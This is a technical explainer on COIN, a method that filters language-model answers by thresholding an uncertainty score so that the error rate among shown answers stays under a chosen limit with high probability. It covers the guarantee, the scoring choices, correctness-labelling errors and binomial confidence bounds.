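# COIN: filtering language-model answers with an upper confidence bound on the error rate

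## What the method promises

COIN is a statistical filter for question-answering systems built on large language models. The model answers every question, but COIN withholds any answer whose estimated uncertainty is above a cut-off. It sets the cut-off so that the error rate among the answers shown will very probably stay under a limit the user picked beforehand. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) proposed the method in *COIN* as a defence against hallucination, meaning plausible but wrong output.

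### Why a confidence cut-off is not enough

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines two measures for a system that may decline to answer: coverage, the share of inputs it accepts, and risk, its average loss on those inputs. Neither means much alone, because a system can avoid all errors by refusing every input, or reach full coverage by accepting every input at the underlying model's error rate. The COIN literature usually calls coverage "retention".

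The system gives each answer an uncertainty score, which is lower when the model seems surer. The score might measure how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options of a multiple-choice question, or how much ten sampled answers to an open question disagree in meaning. The operator then fixes a threshold t, and the system accepts an answer if its score is at most t.

Choosing a t that looks strict does not guarantee a low error rate, because the scale of the score has no fixed relation to that rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, warn that a classifier's probabilities may be arbitrarily overfit, so predictions given a probability of 90 percent need not be right nine times in ten. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, point out that the uncertainty score can stay low when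 a model is overconfident in an error, so the filter accepts the wrong answer.

The error rate among accepted answers can depend heavily on the choice of confidence score. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) ranked a network's outputs on ImageNet, a large image-labelling benchmark, by two confidence measures and accepted the top 60 percent under each. The error rate among accepted images was 10 percent with one measure and more than 20 percent with the other, so accepting only the surest 60 percent does not by itself fix the error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv concluded that a score need only rank answers sensibly, and that the error rate has to be determined separately.

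The operator chooses the threshold using a calibration set of questions with known answers, reserved for this purpose. Suppose the set has 1,000 questions and the model answers 700 correctly. At some threshold the system accepts 400 answers, of which 24 are wrong. Retention is 40 percent. Power, the share of correct answers that the system accepts, is 376 out of 700, or about 54 percent. The observed error rate among accepted answers is 6 percent.

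That 6 percent is the error rate on 400 particular answers, though. Another thousand questions from the same source could easily have produced 16 errors or 33, and the operator cares about future questions.

### The promise

The key quantity is the selective risk R(t), the probability that an answer is wrong given that its uncertainty score is at most t.

$$R(t) = \Pr(\text{answer is wrong} \mid \text{score} \le t)$$

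This is El-Yaniv and Wiener's risk, where each wrong answer counts as a loss of one. Wang and colleagues call it the true conditional failure rate. Nobody can observe it, because it covers every question from the source, including future ones.

The user supplies two numbers. The risk limit α is the highest selective risk the user will tolerate. The failure allowance δ is the tolerated probability that calibration goes wrong and yields a threshold whose selective risk is above α. COIN uses the calibration set to pick a threshold, written t̂, and the promise is

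$$\Pr\big(R(\hat t) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The probability here is over the draw of the calibration set. Wang and colleagues first state this goal with t in place of t̂, which can mislead. If the threshold is fixed in advance, R(t) is a single number, either below α or not, so the outer probability can only be 0 or 1. With t̂ it can take values in between, because t̂ depends on which calibration questions were drawn.

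With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the inner layer, R(t̂) ≤ 0.10, means that if questions kept arriving from the same source forever, at most one in ten of the answers that passed this filter would be wrong.

The outer layer of the guarantee concerns variation between calibration sets. If a thousand teams each drew a calibration set of the same size from the same source and ran the same procedure, on average at least 950 would get a threshold whose selective risk is 10 percent or less. The others, up to 50 on average, would get a threshold whose risk is above 10 percent. The guarantee doesn't limit how far above, and a team can't tell from its own calibration data whether it is one of them.

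Statisticians have used two-part guarantees like this since the 1940s. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) traces them to tolerance regions. A tolerance region is designed to contain, say, 90 percent of future observations with 99 percent probability over the data used to build it.

δ is the chance that a calibration fails, though it is often misread as a chance of failure that recurs with each question or each day. An operator usually calibrates once, which fixes both t̂ and R(t̂). If that calibration was bad, the filter stays bad until somebody recalibrates it.

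The promise also does not apply to any single answer. R(t̂) is an average over all accepted answers, from those the model was surest of to those that barely passed, and the ones that barely passed may well be wrong far more often than one time in ten.

The guarantee also does not apply to each topic separately. Suppose 90 percent of accepted answers concern general knowledge and 5 percent of those are wrong, while the remaining 10 percent concern drug doses and half of those are wrong. The overall error rate among accepted answers (the selective risk) is 9.5 percent, which meets a 10 percent limit despite the high error rate on drug doses.

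A particular batch can exceed the limit too. If the true selective risk is 8 percent, which is within the limit, a batch of 100 accepted answers will still contain more than ten errors about 18 percent of the time. At a true risk of exactly 10 percent, that happens in about 42 percent of batches. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate on their test questions sometimes rises above α, and attribute this to finite samples. That explanation is reasonable, but an error rate above α on one test set could equally come from one of the bad calibrations that δ allows for, and one such result isn't enough to tell which is the cause.

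Finally, the method does not guarantee that the filter will accept many answers. If a model gets at least 20 percent of its answers wrong at every level of uncertainty, no threshold achieves α = 0.10, and the filter should withhold everything. The filter does not make the model more accurate, and it can only be as selective as the uncertainty score is good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

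All of this assumes that calibration questions and future questions are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), each drawn separately from one fixed source.

### How COIN goes about it

COIN is a loose acronym for the method's three stages: calibration set error analysis, upper bound construction and threshold selection. First, for a candidate threshold, COIN counts how many calibration answers would pass and how many of those are wrong. Second, it uses the two counts to compute an upper confidence bound, which is at or above the selective risk at that threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. For the 24 errors in 400 answers above, with δ = 0.05, the bound from exact binomial probabilities is a little over 8 percent. Third, it repeats this over the candidate thresholds and keeps the loosest one whose bound, along with the bounds at all stricter thresholds, is at most α. These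 stages are all completed before deployment, so for each new question the system only has to compute a score and compare it with the chosen threshold.

### Two meanings of "FDR"

Wang and colleagues call R(t) the false discovery rate (FDR), which may confuse readers from statistics because the term has a different meaning in multiple testing. There, a researcher tests a batch of hypotheses at once and selects the ones that pass. The FDR is the expected share of those selections that are false, counted as zero if nothing is selected.

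For a threshold fixed in advance the gap between the two is easy to work out. Let ρ be the probability that the system accepts an answer, and let a batch contain m independent questions. If the system accepts at least one answer, the expected share of wrong ones among those accepted is R(t). If it accepts none, the share is zero by convention. So

$$\text{FDR} = R(t)\,\big(1 - (1-\rho)^m\big).$$

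With a selective risk of 20 percent and ρ = 0.30, a batch of one question has an FDR of only 6 percent, because the method selects nothing from most such batches. With ten questions the FDR is 19.4 percent, and with a hundred it is practically equal to the selective risk. Bai and Jin (2026) note in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* that, more generally, the expected error share approaches the risk conditional on acceptance as the batch grows.

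In large batches, the remaining difference between the guarantees is what each averages over. An FDR guarantee in the multiple-testing sense typically averages over calibration sets as well as test batches, so a procedure could satisfy "FDR at most 10 percent" if half of all calibrations led to a selective risk of 4 percent and the other half to 16 percent. COIN's guarantee with δ = 0.05 rules that out, because at most 5 percent of calibrations may exceed the limit and in this example half of them do.

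On the other hand, COIN's guarantee would still hold for a procedure whose error rate was exactly 10 percent in 95 calibrations out of 100, even if every answer it let through in the other five was wrong. Its average error rate would then be 14.5 percent. The example is absurd, but it shows that neither guarantee implies the other.

This matters when comparing methods. Gui, Jin and Ren's *Conformal Alignment* (2024), the main baseline in COIN's experiments, controls FDR in the batch sense, so the two methods don't control quite the same quantity even when both are set to "FDR 0.10". Wang and colleagues also use "FDR" for the error rate they observe on a test set, which is a result from one sample, not a probability or an expectation. Geifman and El-Yaniv's term, "selective risk", avoids this confusion.

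### Where COIN came from

El-Yaniv and Wiener credit Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers with the idea of letting a classifier refuse to answer. Those papers gave solutions for the case where the underlying probabilities are fully known. El-Yaniv and Wiener described a system that would be more useful in practice. The user supplies an error limit, say 2 percent, and a modest sample of labelled data, and the system returns a classifier that very probably respects the limit while refusing as little as possible. But their theorems covered only the noise-free case, in which some classifier under consideration is perfect.

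Geifman and El-Yaniv dropped that restriction and applied the idea to already trained neural networks. Their guarantee, like COIN's, is that the probability over the labelled sample of the selective risk exceeding the target is below δ. They too put a threshold on a confidence score and computed an exact binomial bound. On ImageNet, they guaranteed with probability 99.9 percent that the network's top five guesses would miss the correct label for at most 2 percent of accepted images, while accepting almost 60 percent of images.

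In 2021, work on distribution-free risk control generalised this. "Distribution-free" means that the guarantee holds whatever the shape of the data distribution, as long as calibration and future data are drawn from the same one. Bates and colleagues used upper confidence bounds to control any loss that can only shrink as the system's output set grows. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) removed that condition by treating each candidate setting as a hypothesis to test. One of their examples is a classifier that may abstain, where the risk is R(t), the error rate among accepted predictions.

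Wang and colleagues posted COIN in June 2025, and the conference version, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), *COIN*, appeared in the AAAI proceedings on 14 March 2026. They say they follow the idea in *Learn then Test*. They also call selective question answering under a limit on the error rate under-explored and do not cite Geifman and El-Yaniv, which makes the promise look newer than it is. COIN adds the application to generated text, where even deciding whether an answer is correct requires a procedure of its own, and a particular rule for searching the thresholds.

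The paper contrasts COIN with conformal prediction, the best-known distribution-free method, which returns a set of candidate answers that contains a correct one with at least a chosen probability. The set may also contain several wrong answers, so the user still has to choose. COIN shows one answer or none, and its guarantee concerns how often the answers it shows are wrong.

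## Preparing the calibration data: answers, uncertainty scores and correctness labels

For every calibration question, COIN's first stage needs an uncertainty score and a label marking the model's answer right or wrong. The later stages use only these scores and labels. Producing them requires a model, a prompt, a decoding method, a formula for the score and a correctness check (the rule or judge that assigns the label). The operator has to choose all five before looking at any calibration label.

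### Why these choices come first

"Model" here means one exact version, since an update can change both answers and scores. Decoding turns the model's probabilities into text. Wang and colleagues use beam search, which follows several partial answers at once (here five) and returns the most probable complete one. They cap open-ended answers at 32 tokens, or word pieces. The deployed system has to use the same settings as calibration, and a threshold calibrated on scores from ten sampled answers can't be reused for scores from five.

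Small details in how a model's answer is read can change which answer is recorded. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) took the option letter to which each model gave the highest probability as its answer. Jais, a model built for Arabic, often put its probability on Arabic letters. Counting only Latin letters, instead of both alphabets, changed its chosen option on 1,746 of 4,927 Arabic questions, although accuracy barely moved (0.297 against 0.308). A filter calibrated under one counting rule and run under the other would filter answers chosen differently from those it was calibrated on.

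The upper confidence bound comes from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of errors in a sample when nobody used that sample to choose the filter. Suppose an operator tries 20 prompts on the calibration set and keeps whichever gives the lowest bound at a given threshold. Suppose also that every prompt has a true selective risk just above the 10 percent limit. Any one of them has up to a 5 percent chance of drawing a lucky sample and passing. If the luck were independent across prompts, the chance that at least one passes would be as high as

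$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Much of the same chance variation affects the results of all prompts tried on the same questions, so the real figure would be lower. It could still be well above 5 percent, and the operator has no easy way to tell how far above. The same problem arises when the operator tries several scores, similarity cut-offs or judges.

The remedy is a separate tuning split, where the operator can make as many comparisons as the data allow before taking only the winner to the calibration set. The binomial argument then holds for the calibration questions because they were not used to make the choice. Mariya used a small development sample in a similar way, comparing three prompt endings on 50 questions and choosing by whether the model put its probability on option letters, not by accuracy.

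In the later paper *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), COIN's lead author and colleagues used 10 percent of their questions to pick candidate thresholds, 35 percent to certify them, 25 percent for final calibration and the rest for testing. They merged repeated questions before splitting the data so that copies of one question could not land in different parts. This reduced TriviaQA, a benchmark of open trivia questions, from 17,944 rows to 9,961 questions.

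The COIN experiments have only calibration and test data, and Wang and colleagues compare uncertainty scores by their power on the test questions. This comparison is useful for readers, but an operator choosing a score for a new application should compare scores on separate tuning data.

### The scores COIN uses

The uncertainty score can be any number the system can compute without knowing the right answer. By default, Wang and colleagues use predictive entropy for multiple-choice questions and semantic entropy for open-ended ones.

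Predictive entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the options. If option k has probability p_k, the score is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

For a question with five options, probabilities of 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.45. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 give 1.39, close to the maximum of 1.61, which occurs when all five options are equally likely. With a threshold of 1.0, COIN would accept the first answer and withhold the second.

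Some commercial models do not provide probabilities. For these models, Wang and colleagues sample 20 answers and use each option's share of the samples instead.

The same answer to an open question can be worded in many ways, so semantic entropy groups answers by meaning. The system samples ten answers, puts two in the same group if each implies the other, and computes the entropy of the group shares. Suppose the question is which city hosted the 1964 Summer Olympics, and seven samples mean Tokyo, two Rome and one Mexico City. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.80. If the seven Tokyo answers came in three wordings, four of one, two of another and one of a third, the entropy over exact strings would be 1.47, because differences in wording would count as uncertainty about the city. When the model's probabilities are available, each group's share can instead be computed from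 the summed probabilities of its answers.

The ten samples are separate from the answer the user sees, which comes from beam search, so the score would still be 0.80 if beam search had returned Rome. COIN's proof treats the score as a fixed function of the question, but a score computed from random samples can vary for the same question. This doesn't matter as long as the system draws fresh samples in the same way for every question, because the pairs of score and label are then still independent draws from the same distribution.

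The other three scores, Ecc, Deg and EigV, come from Lin, Trivedi and Sun. They use pairwise similarities between the ten samples instead of hard groups, treating the samples as a network in which similar answers have strong links.

- Deg is the average dissimilarity between pairs. If answers within a group in the Olympic example have similarity 1 and all others 0, Deg is 0.46.
- EigV uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the network to give a soft count of the separate groups. In the same example it is exactly 3.
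- Ecc places the answers in a space derived from the network and measures how far they lie from their centre.

In practice, similarities fall between 0 and 1, so these scores vary more finely than in the example. EigV gave the best power overall in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

### What a weak score costs

The guarantee holds even if the uncertainty score is poor. A poor score leaves more errors among the accepted calibration answers, which raises the bound. If the score were a random number, the selective risk at every threshold would equal the model's overall error rate, and if that rate were well above the limit, the filter would almost always withhold every answer.

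Retention depends on how the answers are ranked, as Geifman and El-Yaniv concluded. If a model stated a confidence of 0.6 for every right answer and 0.5 for every wrong one, its confidence would be badly calibrated, but the filter could still be perfect. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* and also give an example of poor ranking. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, with rewards for correctness alone. On a set of multi-step questions, its average stated confidence was 1.00 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong. Rescaling these numbers cannot improve the filter, because it leaves their order unchanged.

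AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well an uncertainty score ranks answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.81 in one test and 0.74 in another. Semantic density, which measures how closely the samples cluster around the answer being judged, was slightly better at 0.84 and 0.76. One score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.47, a little worse than guessing.

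Option probabilities worked well in tests by Wang, Ye and colleagues on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. AUROCs were 0.80 to 0.85 on CommonsenseQA, a five-option benchmark, and 0.88 to 0.92 on school science questions. They were lower on medical exams, where Mariya measured 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B in English and only 0.58 for Jais in Arabic. Even an AUROC of 0.73 was useful, since answering only the 20 percent of English questions with the lowest uncertainty cut Qwen's error rate from 44 percent to 10 percent. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the figures may not hold for the strongest ones.

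AUROC alone also doesn't determine how many answers can be retained. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was almost the same on TriviaQA (0.82) and CommonsenseQA (0.83). Yet with a 20 percent limit on the error rate, Wang, Ye and colleagues found a threshold they could certify in all 100 repetitions on CommonsenseQA and in only 2 of 100 on TriviaQA. The model answered 80 percent of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly but only 45 percent of the TriviaQA ones, so few TriviaQA answers lay in a region with a low error rate. The error rate among the most certain answers is therefore a better basis for comparing uncertainty scores on tuning data than AUROC alone.

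### Tied scores

Scores built from a few samples take few distinct values. When ten answers are grouped, there are only 42 possible sets of group sizes, so semantic entropy computed from group counts has at most 42 possible values, however many questions are scored. With five answers, the limit is seven. Questions with the same value pass or fail together, so each distinct value gives one usable threshold.

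The largest tie is often at a score of zero, where all the samples agree. Suppose 450 of 1,000 calibration questions have this score, and 60 of those answers are wrong. The strictest threshold that accepts any answers then has an observed error rate of 13 percent. With a limit of 10 percent, the filter has to withhold everything, even if a finer score could pick out 300 safe answers from the 450.

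Luo and colleagues had this problem with stated confidence. They wanted 75 percent accuracy on medical exam questions from the model trained on correctness alone. The strictest possible threshold, accepting only answers with a stated confidence of 1.0, gave 66.6 percent.

Scores computed from probabilities can also tie when they are rounded. Wang, Ye and colleagues computed 10,956 entropies for Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA, and all were distinct. After rounding to 12 decimal places, 1,507 were identical because the model's probabilities were so close to 0 and 1. Rounding hardly affected retention in their tests, but software that stores scores at low precision could create large ties unnoticed.

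One fix is to give each question an independent random number and use it to order tied scores, as Wang, Ye and colleagues do. The filter can then accept part of a tied group, which helps when accepting the whole group would exceed the limit but accepting half would not. It can't help in the example with 450 questions, because a random half of that group should have the same 13 percent error rate.

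More samples give finer-grained scores and are more likely to include rare meanings. An answer that the model gives 5 percent of the time is missing from ten samples about 60 percent of the time, so the computed entropy tends to be too low. *SENECA* (2026) corrects small-sample entropy by estimating the probability of the answers missing from the sample. But more samples require more computation for every question, and Wang and colleagues found that going from ten samples to five on TriviaQA did not reduce power.

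### Deciding which answers are right

For multiple-choice questions, an answer is correct if the chosen letter matches the answer key. For open answers, Wang and colleagues try three looser checks, each of which compares the model's answer with a reference answer.

By default, COIN judges correctness by sentence similarity. A small language model converts the answer and the reference answer into vectors, and the answer counts as correct if the vectors' similarity is above 0.7. This tolerates rewording, but it can also accept an answer that differs from the reference only in a date.

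Two-way entailment uses a classifier that predicts whether one text implies another. An answer counts as correct only if it and the reference answer imply each other. An answer with an extra correct detail can fail this test because the reference answer does not imply that detail.

The third check uses a model as a judge. On a set of questions about images, Wang and colleagues ask Qwen2.5-3B whether the answer matches the reference and accept only the replies "Correct" and "Wrong". In *SENECA*, the judge instead rates the answer's consistency with the reference from 0 to 100, and a rating above 70 counts as correct.

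Each check has a cut-off or a prompt that affects how many answers it passes. Lowering the similarity cut-off from 0.7 to 0.6 would reduce the error count and make the filter look better, even though the answers would be the same. The cut-off is therefore one of the choices to settle beforehand.

### When the labels are wrong

COIN counts an answer as an error if it fails the check. Its guarantee therefore limits the share of accepted answers that would fail the check, which may differ from the share that are false.

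Let R be the true selective risk, b the share of wrong answers that the check passes, and c the share of right answers that it fails. Among accepted answers, a fraction R are wrong, and the check fails a share 1 − b of those. The remaining fraction 1 − R are right, and the check fails a share c of those. The measured risk M is the sum:

$$M = R(1-b) + (1-R)c.$$

Solving for the true risk gives

$$R = \frac{M - c}{1 - b - c},$$

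provided b + c is less than 1. With a measured risk of 0.05, b = 0.2 and c = 0, the true risk is 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625. A filter certified at 5 percent would then be letting through 25 percent more errors than its label suggests. A larger calibration set would not help, since it only brings the estimate closer to M.

Labelling wrong answers as correct makes the filter look safer than it is, and labelling correct answers as wrong makes it look riskier. The two effects cancel when R = c/(b + c). The measured risk is too high when R is below this value and too low when R is above it.

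Recent evidence suggests that model judges err mostly by being too strict. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compares automatic checks with human fact-checking of 384 answers to open questions. The checks are exact string matching, two small models trained to compare answers (BEM and PEDANTS), judges built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the paper's own judge, FactForm, which consults facts retrieved from Wikipedia when the reference is not enough to decide whether an answer is correct. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) makes a similar comparison for answers to legal questions. Its judge agreed with the human raters on 88.3 percent of all answers, failed 10.8 percent that the humans marked right, and passed 0.9 percent that they marked wrong. The humans marked 72 percent right and 28 percent wrong overall. The last column below applies the formula to a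 filter with a true risk of 5 percent.

| Correctness check | Wrong answers passed (b) | Right answers failed (c) | Measured risk at a true risk of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (Feng and colleagues) | 1.0% | 82.1% | 83% |
| BEM (Feng and colleagues) | 39.5% | 15.3% | 18% |
| PEDANTS (Feng and colleagues) | 31.8% | 16.4% | 19% |
| Judge, five-point scale (Feng and colleagues) | 7.1% | 16.1% | 20% |
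| Judge, right or wrong (Feng and colleagues) | 2.7% | 19.8% | 24% |
| FactForm (Feng and colleagues) | 7.3% | 8.2% | 12% |
| Judge, legal questions (*Beyond Case Law*) | 3.2% | 15.0% | 19% |

With any of these checks, a filter with a true risk of 5 percent would fail to meet a 10 percent limit. Even a filter that let through no errors would have a measured risk of c. So for open questions, a strict check can reduce retention far more than a mediocre uncertainty score does.

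Much of the strictness comes from the reference answers. Feng and colleagues looked at 26 correct answers that the dataset's own labels marked wrong. Judges that saw only the references gave these 26 answers average scores of about 0.3 out of 1, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. Removing the reference without supplying facts makes judges less accurate. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) cites a drop of 5 to 18 percentage points on VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges of reasoning answers. This is a problem for calibrating on real user questions, which rarely come with reference answers.

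The table's rates are averages over all answers, while the formula needs b and c among the accepted ones. Answers the model is sure of may be easier to match, which would lower c. In one of COIN's TriviaQA tests, the filter accepted more than half of the correct answers at a risk limit of 0.11, which would hardly be possible if the similarity check had marked 15 percent of the accepted correct answers as wrong. b may be higher among accepted answers, which is more worrying, because a judge with the same misconceptions as the model will pass the errors that the model is surest of. If b were 0.5 among accepted answers instead of 0.2, a measured risk of 0.05 would mean a true risk of 0.10.

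Bad labels can also lead to a poor choice of score on the tuning split. In a pilot with 141 test answers, Feng and colleagues used exact-match labels to choose between ways of adjusting a model's stated confidence. The chosen rules beat the raw confidence when judged by those labels but lost to it when judged by human labels. At a threshold of 0.8, the chosen rules accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 and rejected only 8 more wrong ones. On a fresh set of questions, the reversal was much smaller and could have been chance.

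### What human labels add

The operator can estimate b and c by having people label a random subsample of the automatically labelled answers and counting where the two sets of labels disagree. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model's overall accuracy, using Rogan and Gladen's 1978 correction, which is equivalent to the formula for R above. The paper's confidence interval includes the uncertainty in b and c. For a judge with b = 0.3 and c = 0.1 that passes 30 percent of answers, it takes about 200 human labels to get an interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

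The sample has to include answers that the check passed, because the errors it missed are among them. The sample need not be uniform. Feng and colleagues had people label all 167 answers on which FactForm and the reference-based judges disagreed, plus a random 233 of the other 831, and then weighted the results to represent the whole set.

Point estimates of b and c are not enough for COIN, which needs an upper bound on risk. Since (1 − R)c cannot be negative, R is at most M/(1 − b). The operator can therefore take the cautious option of ignoring c and lowering the limit on measured risk from α to α(1 − b), using an upper bound for b. Suppose people find 40 wrong answers among the accepted ones, and the judge had marked 4 of them correct. The 95 percent upper bound on b is about 21 percent, so a 10 percent limit on true risk becomes a 7.9 percent limit on measured risk. If calibration also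 has a failure allowance of 5 percent, the chance that at least one of the two steps fails is at most 10 percent. The adjustment assumes that b is no higher at the threshold COIN picks than in the sample.

At a true risk of 6 percent, finding those 40 wrong answers means checking roughly 670 accepted answers by hand. An operator with that many human labels might do better to calibrate on them directly and drop the judge. The guarantee would then cover errors as judged by humans, whose labels are also imperfect. Feng and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on 44 of 400 answers.

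## Turning error counts into an upper bound

COIN's second stage computes the upper confidence bound on the selective risk R(t) from m, the number of calibration answers the filter accepts at threshold t, and w, the number of those that are wrong. Here t is fixed in advance, because searching over many thresholds needs a further argument.

### Why the error count is binomial

Each calibration question has one of three outcomes: the filter withholds the answer, accepts a right answer or accepts a wrong one. If ρ is the probability of acceptance and R is short for R(t), the three outcomes have probabilities 1 − ρ, ρ(1 − R) and ρR. Because the questions are i.i.d., a calibration set of n questions amounts to n independent draws from these three outcomes. The probability of accepting m answers, w of them wrong, is

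$$\frac{n!}{w!\,(m-w)!\,(n-m)!}\,(\rho R)^w\,\big(\rho(1-R)\big)^{m-w}\,(1-\rho)^{n-m}.$$

The probability of accepting m answers, right or wrong, is

$$\frac{n!}{m!\,(n-m)!}\,\rho^m(1-\rho)^{n-m}.$$

Dividing the first by the second gives the probability of w errors among m accepted answers:

$$\Pr(w \mid m) = \binom{m}{w} R^w (1-R)^{m-w}.$$

The acceptance probability ρ cancels, leaving the binomial distribution with parameters m and R. This is the distribution of the number of "wrong" results in m tosses of a coin that comes up "wrong" with probability R.

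The number m is random, since another calibration set would have a different number of accepted answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore prove their bound for each possible m and then average over m. If the bound fails with probability at most δ for every m, it fails with probability at most δ overall.

Wang and colleagues reach the same binomial result, but one step in their appendix is wrong. Let Z be 1 if the answer to question X is correct, and let I be 1 if the filter accepts it. The appendix states that

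$$\Pr(Z = z \mid I = 1, X) = \Pr(Z = z).$$

If this were true, accepted answers would be right as often as answers in general, so R(t) would be the same at every threshold and filtering would be useless. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the error rate was 30 percent overall but 6 percent among accepted answers.

The right-hand side was probably meant to be Pr(Z = z | X). That version is true if the uncertainty score depends only on the question, because acceptance then adds no information beyond the question. It can be false if the score comes from random samples and the system shows one of those samples as its answer. Even for a given question, an answer that agrees with most of the other samples is more likely to pass and more likely to be right.

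The binomial result needs neither version. The derivation above assumes only that each question's pair of score and label is an independent draw from one distribution, whatever the relationship between scores and correctness. The appendix's next equation correctly averages over accepted questions only, so the mistake does not affect the bound.

### The Clopper–Pearson bound

Let F(w; r) be the probability of seeing w or fewer errors in m accepted answers if the risk were r:

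$$F(w; r) = \sum_{j=0}^{w} \binom{m}{j} r^j (1-r)^{m-j}.$$

This probability falls as r rises. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the largest risk at which so few errors would still have probability at least δ:

$$U(w) = \max\{\, r : F(w; r) \ge \delta \,\}.$$

Suppose the filter accepts 400 calibration answers and 28 are wrong, an observed error rate of 7.0 percent. If the true risk were 8 percent, there would be 28 or fewer errors about 26 percent of the time, so a true risk of 8 percent is plausible. That probability falls to about 9 percent at a true risk of 9 percent, and to 2.4 percent at a true risk of 10 percent. It equals 5 percent at a true risk of about 9.5 percent, so the upper bound for δ = 0.05 is about 9.5 percent.

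The bound is much older than machine learning. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, published charts for reading off such limits and for planning sample sizes. Software now gets the bound from the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1:

$$U(w) = \text{the } 1-\delta \text{ quantile of } \mathrm{Beta}(w+1,\; m-w).$$

We can see why by drawing m random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and counting each one below r as an error. The number of errors is binomial with parameters m and r. It is at most w exactly when the (w + 1)th smallest number is at least r, and that number has a Beta(w + 1, m − w) distribution. So F(w; r) is the probability that this beta variable exceeds r, and the r that makes this probability δ is the 1 − δ quantile of the distribution.

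The bound fails when U(w) is below the true risk R. By the definition of U, this happens only if F(w; R) < δ. Let k be the largest error count with F(k; R) < δ. The bound can then fail only if the calibration set has k or fewer errors, which has probability F(k; R) < δ. If no such k exists, the bound never fails.

Statisticians call this bound "exact" because it uses binomial probabilities without approximation, but its chance of failing is usually somewhat below δ. Error counts are whole numbers, so the failure probability changes in jumps. With 400 accepted answers and a true risk of 10 percent, the bound is below 10 percent if there are 29 or fewer errors, which happens about 3.6 percent of the time. The MIT course handout *Confidence Intervals for the binomial parameter p* (2015) therefore uses the word "secure" instead and keeps "precise" for intervals whose coverage is exactly the stated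 level.

Despite that slack, Geifman and El-Yaniv call this bound the tightest possible. To see why, suppose another rule, whose bound never decreases as the error count rises, gives a bound V below U(w) for some count w. Take a true risk R between V and U(w). The other rule's bound is then below R whenever there are w or fewer errors, and since R is below U(w), the probability of that is more than δ. Any such rule that improves on Clopper–Pearson at some count therefore breaks the guarantee at some risk.

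Three details matter when programming the bound.

- If every accepted answer is wrong, m − w is zero and the beta distribution is undefined. The bound should then be 1, as in the MIT handout. It should also be 1 if the filter accepts nothing.
- Many libraries return a two-sided interval. The upper end of a 95 percent interval leaves only 2.5 percent above it, and for 28 errors in 400 it is about 0.100, not 0.095. The one-sided 95 percent bound is the upper end of a 90 percent interval.
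- The binomial function needs the number of errors. Angelopoulos and Bates give the same bound for image classification, but their formula has the observed error rate in that position. Typed in literally, it would have the computer look up 0.07 errors in 400, which most software treats as none, and the bound would come out at 0.7 percent.

### The Hoeffding bound

Wang and colleagues also offer a simpler bound from Hoeffding's inequality. It is the observed error rate plus a margin that depends only on m and δ:

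$$H(w) = \frac{w}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For 28 errors in 400 with δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.061 and the bound is about 0.131.

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, obtains this formula by loosening the exact bound in two steps, which also proves that it can never be the lower of the two. Let q = w/m be the observed error rate and r a risk above it. The first step applies Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative quantity exceeds a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Applied to the exponential of −λ times the error count, for any λ > 0, it gives

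$$F(w; r) \le e^{\lambda w}\big(1 - r + re^{-\lambda}\big)^m.$$

Choosing the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest turns this into

$$F(w; r) \le e^{-m\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r) = q\ln\frac{q}{r} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-r}.$$

KL, the relative entropy, measures how far apart the two error rates are. The second step replaces it with something simpler. As a function of q, KL and its slope are both zero at q = r, and its second derivative is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is never less than 4. KL is therefore at least 2(r − q)², and

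$$F(w; r) \le e^{-2m(r-q)^2}.$$

At r = U(w), the Clopper–Pearson bound, the left-hand side is at least δ, so the right-hand side is too. Rearranging gives U(w) ≤ H(w). If U(w) is below q, which requires an unusually large δ, the inequality still holds because H(w) is never below q. This also proves that the Hoeffding bound is valid, since a risk at or below U(w) is also at or below H(w).

Most of the looseness comes from the second step. For 28 errors in 400, the exact bound is 0.095, the bound after the first step is about 0.106, and the final bound is 0.131. The value 4 is the second derivative at an error rate of one half, where error counts vary most. They vary much less at 7 percent, but Hoeffding's margin is the same at both rates.

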